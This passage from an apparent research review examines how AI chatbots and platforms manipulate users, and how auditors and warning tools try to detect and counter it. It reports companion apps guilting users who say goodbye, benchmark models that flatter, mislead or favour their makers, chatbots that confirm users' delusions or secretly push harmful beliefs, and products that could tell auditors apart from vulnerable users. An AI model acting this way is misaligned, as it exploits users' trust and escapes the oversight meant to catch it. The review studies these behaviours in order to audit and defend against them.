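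| Baseline | Change it accepts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | None | It preserves bad habits and penalises learning |
| Preferences under random content | Whatever random content would cause | Random content also changes people |
| Preferences under a trusted policy | Whatever that policy would cause | Someone has to decide which policy to trust |
| Preferences at each moment | Any change that leaves the person satisfied | It rewards making people easier to please |

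Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the best action. They also note that the same mathematics can describe a welcome change. If Bob instead disliked exercise until an assistant got him started, many people would side with the later Bob. The numbers are identical in both stories, so we can't use them to calculate which Bob to side with.

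One response is to limit how much a system may change people, in any direction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping the change at each step and the total change over a given period, both measured against a reference policy. Where preferences cannot be observed directly, an auditor could instead compare people's choices in a fixed situation. These limits would reduce the damage from a bad objective, and the developer would not have to rank people's preferences. But they would treat quitting smoking the same as starting, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right reference depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

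Removing the incentive to change Bob seems a better first step than limiting how much the system changes him, because it addresses how the change comes about. Some philosophical tests likewise look at how an influence works rather than at its result. A developer can agree that a system shouldn't be rewarded for making Bob a believer without deciding what Bob ought to believe. This approach still requires a default for how Bob would have developed, but an error in that default may do less harm when the system isn't rewarded for changing him.

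Developers could also ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. In another of the 2024 paper's examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Months later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. There would be a good case for refusing if the assistant had spent those months soothing her worries because she gave it better ratings when she was content, but it is much less clear that it should refuse if she simply changed her mind.

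## Auditing deployed products for manipulation

Outsiders can seldom inspect how a company trained its product, so they must examine its behavior. They can crawl its pages, pose as users or try to elicit manipulation with test prompts. Finding out how the product affects real people usually requires the company's help, because the company holds the logs and decides who gets which version.

### Crawling shops and apps

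Automated crawls work best on dark patterns that are the same for every visitor. An auditor gives a program a list of websites, and the program opens product pages, adds an item to the basket and goes to the checkout, saving text and screenshots. Software then flags features such as countdown timers and pre-ticked boxes for people to review.

In 2019, Mathur and colleagues found many dark patterns across 11,000 shopping websites. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites that work and a 2020 survey that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe newer detectors that need only a screenshot, including one lightweight enough to warn people while they browse.

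A crawler can return to a page after an offer's deadline and check whether the offer is still available, which exposes false urgency that the page's text alone would not reveal. But a crawl can count manipulative designs but not the people they affect, and it is little use for auditing a chatbot, because its replies differ from user to user.

### Test accounts

To examine a product that adapts, auditors open accounts and behave like users. They choose a profile and a routine, such as watching every dieting video to the end and skipping the rest, and record what the service recommends. If two accounts differ in only one respect, the auditors can see whether the service responds to that difference.

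Stravato Emes (2026) warns in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that small differences in account settings, session length or the first items viewed can lead researchers auditing the same platform to quite different conclusions. Platforms also change constantly. Auditors who checked TikTok's compliance with EU rules could not verify whether the company had modified its system during the evaluation period.

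De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, used this method on apps that offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. They had noticed that people often say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, which is when a company that earns money from engagement has most to gain by keeping her there.

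In the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, then sent a stock farewell. Two of the researchers classified the companion's reply to the farewell. The team collected 200 of these replies from each of six apps, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
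| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion used the language of physical restraint, such as describing itself grabbing the user's arm. The headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast. Across all six apps, the rate was 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", although GPT-4o sent every farewell in the audit.

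These rates show what a new user might encounter, but they don't show that the companies planned it. The researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and users create the characters on Character.ai, so some of the pleading may come from characters that users wrote to be possessive.

### From a simulated goodbye to a real one

The audit could not show whether the tactics kept people talking, because the goodbyes came from GPT-4o, which had no reason to leave. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the purpose. Each person then sent a farewell and got either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit.

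After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. That is about 16 times as many messages (the figure in the abstract is "up to 14"), but the multiple is large mainly because hardly anyone replied to a neutral goodbye, and people stayed only 82 seconds longer.

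All five tactics prolonged the conversation, and the researchers found no sign that people stayed because they enjoyed it. The hint made people curious, while the more forceful tactics made them angry enough to answer back. Some of the engagement came from people who were still trying to leave. Among 250 of the conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants said again that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

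In a later experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated a fictional app. They found all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral reply. Replies that described physical restraint or claimed emotional hurt made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the hint had no such effect. If real customers react the same way, market pressure can't be relied on to deter companies from using the hint, the most effective tactic.

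### Benchmarks that provoke a chatbot

A benchmark puts the same prompts to many models and scores the replies by the same rules, so that anyone can compare the models. For DarkBench, Kran and colleagues wrote prompts designed to bring out six kinds of dark pattern and had language models write more in the same style. They sent all 660 prompts to 14 models and used three language models to judge the replies.

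| Category | What counts | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% | 15–86% |
| Anthropomorphism | Posing as a person or as having feelings | 35% | 1–76% |
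| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views dishonestly | 13% | 1–32% |

The overall average was 48%, but the prompts were meant to provoke this behavior, so the figure doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. Some of the categories are also doubtful as manipulation. A user who asks for misinformation and gets it hasn't been manipulated, though the people he sends it to may be, and a summary that changes the meaning may just be a bad summary. The judges also had biases. For example, the Gemini judge was more lenient than the others about brand bias in Google's own models. All 14 models are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current models.

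The more recent *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) replaces single prompts with conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who keeps pressing the tested model to fail, and another model judges the result against one of 809 criteria. Across 48,540 conversations, ten current models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for that. The models differed far more in avoiding harmful behaviour than in showing desirable behaviour, with avoidance rates ranging from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

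The longer format catches failures that a single prompt would miss. In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help weighing a job offer in another city. The model began with a sensible framework for comparing the options. When the user got frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it told him to turn the offer down. He challenged this, and it admitted it had been too certain. Someone who read only the first or the last reply would have seen nothing wrong.

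Individual scores need more caution than the totals. Each criterion rests on 60 conversations (three scenarios, each in a teenage and an adult version, for ten models). Only one of the 60 (1.7%) passed the criterion of not inviting the user to come back or keep talking. If the judge counted ordinary offers of further help as invitations, that score mostly reflects politeness. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to recheck one group of criteria that no model passed. A panel of outside experts agreed with the judge in 83% of the cases where enough of them had rated the same conversation, but they considered the test conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments.

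Both benchmarks test models through the interfaces that developers sell to programmers. The product customers use may add a hidden system prompt, a memory of past chats and extra safeguards, any of which could make it more or less manipulative.

Simulated users who make too few mistakes are a poor guide to who would fall for a false deadline. *ChatBench* (2025) compared GPT-4o posing as a user with real people who were answering questions with a chatbot's help. Without special training, the simulated user failed to reproduce people's mistakes and made them seem much more successful with the chatbot than they were.

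### Company logs and randomised comparisons

Test accounts have no beliefs or savings, so auditors can't use them to measure how a product affects people. A company's logs record what real people did after each recommendation or reply, including what they bought, how long they stayed and whether they cancelled. On their own, the logs show only that people did these things after the recommendation or reply, but they become evidence of an effect when the company randomly assigns people to different versions of the product.

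To audit a recommender this way, the company would give some users the usual ranking algorithm and others a simpler one, such as newest posts first, and compare the groups. These trials can include enormous numbers of users. If belief ratings vary by 22 points, as in the earlier illustration, a trial with a million people in each group could detect an average shift of about 0.06 points.

Changing a ranking can evidently affect attitudes as well as clicks. Kran and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jia and colleagues in which a recommender that promoted prosocial behaviour reduced antidemocratic sentiment without making the service worse to use.

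Ranking posts newest-first is simpler but still not neutral, because it favours whoever posts most. Outsiders usually can't run such a trial, and a company that does will measure what it cares about. Meta's week-long trials of its AI characters, for example, measured engagement.

Stravato Emes argues that even complete platform data can show only what a system did, not how it affected people. That seems right about beliefs and feelings. A log may show that someone watched a run of videos about body image, but the company would have to ask her how she felt about herself afterwards. The claim seems too strong about behaviour, because a randomised trial can show from the logs alone that a new design made people spend more.

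### Real conversations under privacy protection

Developers of chatbots also hold the conversations themselves, which are too private for researchers to read freely and too numerous for them to read at all. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They used a tool called Clio, in which language models do the reading:

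1. A small model discards conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rates the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.
3. It writes a short description of the behaviour in each relevant conversation.
4. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. The researchers see the counts and these summaries but not the conversations.

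The scales measured disempowerment, which is broader than manipulation. A conversation had the potential to disempower a user if it could distort their picture of reality, or if the user let Claude make moral judgements for them or decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In many of these conversations, users asked Claude to judge or decide for them. They wanted ready-made messages to send to a partner, or a verdict on whether the partner was abusive, and Claude supplied them.

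Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. In these, Claude had usually enthusiastically confirmed what the user already believed, such as that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, rather than inventing anything itself. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

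Some conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048%, people had adopted a distorted belief and often acted on it, and in 0.018% they had done something that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude drafted and then regretting it. These rates could be too low, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. But false alarms could make the study's rates too high. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and if the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of them would be false alarms.

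The published check on the classifier doesn't settle this. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates. They have published their prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis.

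The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was below average when users had evidently acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This evidence from a real product supports the worry about training on users' approval, although nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

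The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, or its users, or just the kind of user who leaves ratings.

### What researchers can obtain under EU law

Anthropic chose to do this study and publish it. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data even if the company is unwilling. It applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. According to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*), the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026. The Commission classified it as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

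*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains the two ways researchers can get platform data under Article 40 of the Act. Under Article 40(12), in force since 2023, they ask the platform for publicly visible data, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), fully in force only since October 2025, they can apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. Either way, they must be independent of commercial interests and be studying "systemic risks" in the EU.

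The route to public data has worked badly at X, formerly Twitter. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access for research ahead of the Hungarian elections. After the Commission fined it, X promised free access and faster decisions, and the Commission accepted its plan in July. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) notes that nobody in a public tracker of applications to X had yet obtained direct access, so the promise still needs testing.

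Researchers who do get access may find large gaps in the data. According to studies that Stravato Emes summarises, the official research interfaces leave out about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Users can request their own records and donate them to researchers, but TikTok's files were lists of links, which are useless once the videos disappear.

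Public data would be little help in auditing a chatbot because the conversations are private. An auditor of ChatGPT would have to apply for data under Article 40(4), and that procedure is slow. Most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator has to assess the application and send the company a reasoned request. The company can then ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, written some time after February 2026, describes these steps and reports that the regulator had not yet sent any requests.

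A good first application might ask for the results of randomised trials a company has already run, including any it didn't publish. An auditor would learn more about steering from these results than from millions of posts, and the results would expose far less about individual users. To test individual schedules of rewards, the auditor would also need the offers that nobody saw.

### When the product can tell who is asking

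A personalised product can learn to treat an auditor well and a vulnerable user badly, much as the therapy chatbot in simulations by Williams and colleagues learned to target a few of its users. Lachman (2026) adds in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that watchdogs can't inspect messages a chatbot writes for one person, because nobody else sees them.

The companion-app audit could not have caught this kind of targeting, because De Freitas and colleagues started each conversation afresh so that earlier ones would not affect the results. This made the comparison between apps cleaner, but an app whose messages became more possessive only after weeks of late-night conversations with a lonely user would have looked harmless. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out.

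Auditors can compare matched accounts that differ in one trait. ImpactBench makes a similar comparison between teenage and adult users. Models avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers, but did worse with them on some criteria. For example, they were 26.7 points less likely to suggest small steps that a teenager could try on her own. That gap is only eight conversations out of 30 in each age group, and the scenarios also changed in other ways to suit the user's age, so the difference warrants further study but isn't conclusive.

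An auditor would need about 200 accounts posing as lonely users and 200 posing as other users to reliably detect that a chatbot manipulates 20% of lonely users but only 10% of others. If the auditor doesn't know which trait matters and wants to test every combination of six yes-or-no traits, such as being lonely or in debt, there are 64 profiles. At 200 accounts per profile, that requires 12,800 accounts, each with a convincing history.

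The company could do this more easily from its own logs by comparing how its product treats different groups of real users. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment rose with the user's vulnerability, but vulnerable people also ask for different things, so this alone does not show that Claude treated them worse. A company's customer database would not be enough for such a comparison, because it may contain only the user's age, country and subscription, while a chatbot can respond to loneliness that it picks up from a few sentences. Someone would have to run a classifier over the conversations to find out which users were lonely.

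## Training and warnings that help people resist

Audits are slow and can miss what a product does to a particular user, so researchers have also tried to help users protect themselves by training them in advance or warning them during a conversation.

### Inoculation

Psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, teaches people to recognize manipulative tactics before they encounter them. It usually starts with a warning that someone may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to pay attention. Then it shows them a weakened example of a tactic and explains what is wrong with it. For example, someone about to use an investment chatbot might see "Only three places left!" on an obviously silly offer and learn that sellers invent shortages to stop people comparing prices. In the online game Bad News, players play someone who spreads misinformation and use the tactics themselves.

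Most of the evidence comes from news. Participants judge headlines or posts, some true and some false, and researchers compare those who had the training with those who didn't. A trained person who calls more of the false headlines false may have become better at telling the two apart, or she may have become suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime studies of radar operators, separates these possibilities. If $H$ is the share of false headlines she calls false, and $F$ is the share of true headlines she calls false, a standard measure of discrimination is

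$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that before training she calls 60% of the false headlines and 20% of the true ones false, so $d'$ is about 1.1. If training raises $H$ to 75% and leaves $F$ at 20%, $d'$ rises to 1.5 and she has learned something. If $F$ also rises to 34%, $d'$ is still 1.1. She catches more false headlines only because she now disbelieves more headlines of every kind.

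The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, recounts how researchers disagreed about whether inoculation improves people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information or only makes them more suspicious. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that inoculation had made people more suspicious without improving this ability. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports much the same result from new data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that games and videos both improved the ability without making people more suspicious overall.

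A separate meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, had similar results. Inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of false items by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of true items by 0.20. Training that only made people more suspicious would have lowered both. But inoculation did not significantly change people's willingness to share the false items.

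Stafford still has doubts because all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the group's false headlines were unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of its experiments would not correct for that. He also points to an independent experiment from 2024, which again found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. The larger analysis makes it more likely than not that inoculation helps people sort the kind of material these researchers use, but it is still unclear how far the skill carries over to other material.

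Recognising a manipulative tactic doesn't tell people whether a claim is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it. Participants got better at telling true claims from false ones only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether something is accurate. This makes sense, because a smoker who has learned to spot appeals to fear will spot them in both a doctor's warning and a tonic seller's pitch, and still has to ask which is right.

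The effects of training also wear off. According to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary of experiments, text-based training still showed signs of working after about 30 days, but its effect had weakened. Some participants had a booster after ten days, such as rereading the text or being reminded how to spot the tactics. People who talk to a chatbot every day would presumably need boosters for as long as they used it.

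Manipulation is also harder to spot in conversation than in a headline-sorting exercise. Helpful and manipulative replies arrive mixed together, and nobody asks the user to judge each one while she is busy with something else, such as booking a hotel.

### Labels that name the tactic and the objective

With DISARM, Smith and colleagues instead gave people the information while they talked to the chatbot. The 488 participants first rated eight statements from 0 to 100. Each then picked a topic from the statements they had rated lowest and felt least sure about, and sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot that was secretly pushing them towards a harmful belief.

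Of the participants, 250 saw an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used DISARM, which displayed a warning after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic, labeling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, a sentence on how it might be influencing the user, and the hidden objective it might serve. Users could also view a summary that counted the tactics so far and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

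Smith and colleagues found that people in the ordinary chat moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with 3.3 points for people who had DISARM. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 4, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for the topic and people's starting beliefs.

However, the labels were unusually good because DISARM copied them from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real product would not reveal. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of near-perfect labels, and a tool that had to guess the labels would probably have less effect.

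The 78% reduction is also uncertain, because it is calculated as if manipulation caused the whole 15.3-point rise. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so nobody knows how much ratings would have changed anyway. Participants discussed statements they had rated low, and some of those ratings were probably low by chance and would have risen when participants were asked again. If ratings would have risen by 3 points without any manipulation, DISARM removed almost the whole effect. This problem doesn't affect the 12-point difference between the groups, because the researchers selected topics the same way for both.

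People may also have rated a statement lower just to show that they weren't fooled, since they had just read that the chatbot was trying to make them believe it. A choice that cost them money would have been a better test, but the experiment didn't include one. The closest measure was whether people planned to act on the advice. DISARM lowered this by about half a standard deviation, while it lowered ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations.

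DISARM combined a notice, tags, explanations and a summary, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In an early trial with 12 volunteers, people liked the tags under each reply and rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat. This suggests a simpler version might work nearly as well, though nobody has tested one.

### Briefings, immediate warnings and written replies

AI Watchdog had no access to the chatbot's plan and relied on its classifier to detect dark patterns. When the classifier detected one, an animated dog beside the chat window barked, named the suspected type, and asked a question that invited the user to think again. The dog did not tell the user what to choose.

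Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a week in Paris and then research a presentation on social media, with a chatbot that used ten dark patterns at set points. After each one, the participant either chose between two named options or accepted or declined a suggestion. Compliance is the share of these ten decisions in which people did what the chatbot wanted. The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30:

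| Help given | Compliance | Adjusted p-value, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a dark pattern | 59.3% | 0.073 |
| Immediate warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% | 0.004 |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.147 |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no help. This result is good evidence that an immediate warning can change what people do, but much weaker evidence that the other versions don't work. With 30 people per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 10 percentage points. The briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points, which was significant until the correction for multiple comparisons. The 6-point gap between the briefing and the dismissable warning could easily be due to chance.

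The required reply is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can continue. Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected it to give the best protection because earlier experiments had found that such measures made people less likely to accept a computer's advice automatically. Those experiments mostly involved single decisions, such as whether to accept one recommendation, and even there the results have been mixed. In a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased recommendations.

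In the AI Watchdog experiment, the warning that required a reply did no better than the one people could dismiss, and if anything did worse. The researchers suggest that writing a reply may compete for the attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, or that people asked to explain themselves may persuade themselves to accept its suggestion. They measured neither attention nor effort, so these explanations are guesses. A simpler possibility is that people typed anything to get past the box, since it accepted any text.

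Missing answers may also explain part of the warning's effect, but not plausibly all of it. The last dark pattern in each task fell on the final message, and participants left 54 of those 300 decisions blank, which the researchers counted as resistance. If the barking-dog warning made participants twice as likely to skip that decision, the blanks would account for perhaps 4 of the 18 points by which the warning lowered compliance.

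The clearest benefit was in one hotel choice. The chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than its neighbour, and both were real places that participants could look up. Half of the people without help (15) chose it, compared with 13% (4) of those who got warnings they could dismiss. These are small numbers from one question out of ten, but resisting the chatbot clearly meant choosing better in this case. For many of the other decisions, it is harder to tell whether resisting led to a better choice. For example, a chatbot that flatters someone's taste before suggesting a museum is using a dark pattern, even though the museum may be excellent.

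### Noticing and resisting

In AI Watchdog, the warnings don't seem to have worked by making people notice the manipulation. Participants could click a flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. None of the four kinds of help significantly changed this. People who got dismissable warnings flagged about 4% of the manipulative messages, much the same as people with no help, and afterwards they reported no more awareness of dark patterns than anyone else.

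Flagging is a poor measure of noticing in the groups that got warnings, because people have little reason to report a message when a dog has already barked at it. Others may have noticed something odd and not bothered to click. It is more surprising that reported awareness didn't differ, since the dog had barked about 13 times per person. The barking may have made people pause and check without persuading them that anyone was manipulating them. People could settle half the hotel decision by glancing at the reviews, so for that half they needed only a reason to look.

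Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this reading. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations of a computer's advice reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. This suggests that a warning should help most when people can quickly look up the facts, and less with a question such as whether to retrain as a nurse.

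In shopping experiments, by contrast, people know about the steering and follow it anyway. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular readers each choose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

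| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of correct answers when readers named the books they thought the shop had promoted, with anyone who reported no bias scored as zero. The warning and labels roughly doubled this score but reduced the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true reduction could be between zero and about 12 points, and even a 12-point reduction would have left most of the steering in place.

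People who were shown "Sponsored" labels scored only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that many did not connect the labels with the question about bias. A person may notice and understand a label but regard paid promotion as a normal part of shopping, so the low score is weak evidence that people overlooked the labels.

Readers also had little reason to act on the "Sponsored" labels. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, these were no worse than the others on average, and a reader who liked one lost nothing obvious by choosing it. DISARM's labels were much more informative. They warned that the chatbot was pushing a harmful conclusion, named the method and identified the phrase that used it. This may be why DISARM had a large effect and the "Sponsored" labels did not, although the experiments differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

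*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products in an imaginary purchase. About 61% of participants said they had noticed the steering. Reversing its direction would have changed the choice of roughly 36% of all participants. The effect was smaller among those who noticed, but still statistically significant. Participants were not randomly assigned to notice, so those who did may have been more careful shoppers or met a clumsier sales pitch.

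Knowing about an influence might not be enough to resist it, for several reasons. Suppose a letting company's chatbot quotes a tenant a low rent and leaves out the heating. If the chatbot is labelled as the company's tool for filling flats, she knows to be careful, but she still doesn't know what the heating costs. She could discount what the chatbot says, but she can't work out by how much. The flat may also be the best she can find, in which case taking it is sensible whoever recommended it.

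Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest increased the pressure people felt to follow advice they distrusted. Refusing a human adviser's advice can feel like an accusation, though people may feel this less with a chatbot.

The DISARM conversations also suggest that awareness doesn't automatically lead to resistance. In 40.5% of their messages, people with DISARM went along with the chatbot, as in "Ok thank you, that could be helpful". People who did this more often moved further towards its position (a correlation of 0.28). Those who argued with its claims or asked for other options moved slightly less, while accusing it of manipulation had no reliable link with the direction of the shift. The correlations for arguing (−0.13) and accusing (−0.08) are too close to tell apart with 238 people, and people who are hard to persuade probably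 argue more in the first place, so these results don't justify advising users to argue about content and ignore motives.

In AI Watchdog, people who did well on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more dark patterns but complied just as much, while people who trusted AI more complied more. These correlations have a similar weakness, because the researchers gave both tests after the conversations and the chat could have affected the answers. The results for flattery show the separation between flagging and complying more directly. Participants flagged 4% of the flattering messages and followed the suggestion in 77% of them. They flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, more than any other type, and still complied 73% of the time.

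This means that testing a defence requires observing what people choose, not only asking whether they noticed manipulation. A briefing might only raise awareness, while a warning might change choices without making people more aware.

### Whether warnings also put people off good advice

A person who distrusts everything a chatbot says avoids being manipulated by it but also gets no help from it. Neither DISARM nor AI Watchdog included a group that talked to an honest assistant. Both groups in the DISARM experiment had the same manipulative chatbot, and all five groups in the AI Watchdog experiment had the same scripted dark patterns. The main results could therefore have looked just as good if the warnings had only made people contrary.

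Before 2023, researchers studying inoculation counted how many false headlines people caught but paid too little attention to how many true ones they rejected. The chat experiments have likewise measured the hit rate, $H$, and should now measure the false-alarm rate, $F$.

After participants in the DISARM study learned what the chatbot had been doing, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that such assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further in the group that had DISARM, by about a third of a standard deviation. Some of that caution may be healthy, but it would be harmful if it carried over to an honest assistant.

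AI Watchdog may already have better evidence. Some replies without a planned dark pattern also led to a choice, and the dog barked at a few of these by mistake. Comparing people's choices after these false alarms with the control group's choices at the same points would show whether barking discouraged people from following harmless suggestions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not report those choices.

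A proper test would need four groups of people, using either an honest or a manipulative chatbot, with or without warnings. The same detector should trigger the warnings for both chatbots, and its false alarms should be kept. The test should then measure separately how much the warnings reduce compliance with bad advice and with good advice.

Warnings can do more harm than good if they make people even slightly less likely to follow honest advice, because most advice is honest. Suppose that warnings make people 18 percentage points less likely to follow a manipulative suggestion and 3 points less likely to follow an honest one, and that 50 out of 1,000 suggestions are manipulative. The warnings would prevent 9 bad choices and 28 or 29 good ones. That might still be worthwhile if the bad choices involve someone's savings and the good ones involve restaurants, but not if the honest suggestions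 are to see a doctor.

### Habituation

People stop noticing warnings they see often. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which repeated warnings lost their effect, though changing their appearance slowed the decline. Nobody has measured this for warnings about manipulation in chat. Both experiments lasted a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, so the barking dog may still have been new to participants when the sessions ended.

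False alarms would probably speed up the decline. In the AI Watchdog experiment, more than a third of the replies had a planned dark pattern. On a service that seldom manipulates anyone, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings than they did in that experiment.

A cautious designer would therefore interrupt users rarely. The volunteers in DISARM's early trial found repeated interruptions burdensome, so Smith and colleagues kept one compulsory notice and made everything after it optional. They also delayed that notice, because in the trial it had sometimes appeared before people finished reading the reply it referred to. This fits a brain-imaging study cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, in which people often disregarded messages that interrupted a task but disregarded far fewer that came at a quieter moment.

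A warning system can also make people feel too safe. An interface that labels every trick may implicitly reassure users that it is safe to stay, which Smith and colleagues call a "protective honeypot". Sometimes the best advice is to close the window and ask someone else. Their experiment couldn't show whether DISARM led people to leave, because every participant had to send at least seven messages.

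### Delays before consequential choices

A designer could also save the interruption for when a mistake would be expensive. An app might let a user chat about investments without any warnings, then make her wait before she moves money into a fund. This limits interruptions, and the wait directly counters false urgency. It also doesn't require a manipulation detector, since the app only needs to recognise that the user is about to make a large payment.

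Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a computer security experiment that gives some support for brief delays. Its interfaces temporarily blocked a risky action and drew attention to the important information, and participants were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Unlike a countdown alone, these interfaces gave participants something useful to read during the delay.

A one-day wait would give the user time to talk to a friend, look up the fund's fees or read a review by someone with nothing to sell. If the chatbot had only changed her mood, a night's sleep might change it back. Asif and colleagues reported that the effects of manipulative replies faded over a week, although their measure is hard to interpret. But the chatbot could send her encouraging messages throughout the day, so a waiting period should probably apply to the seller's messages as well as to the payment.

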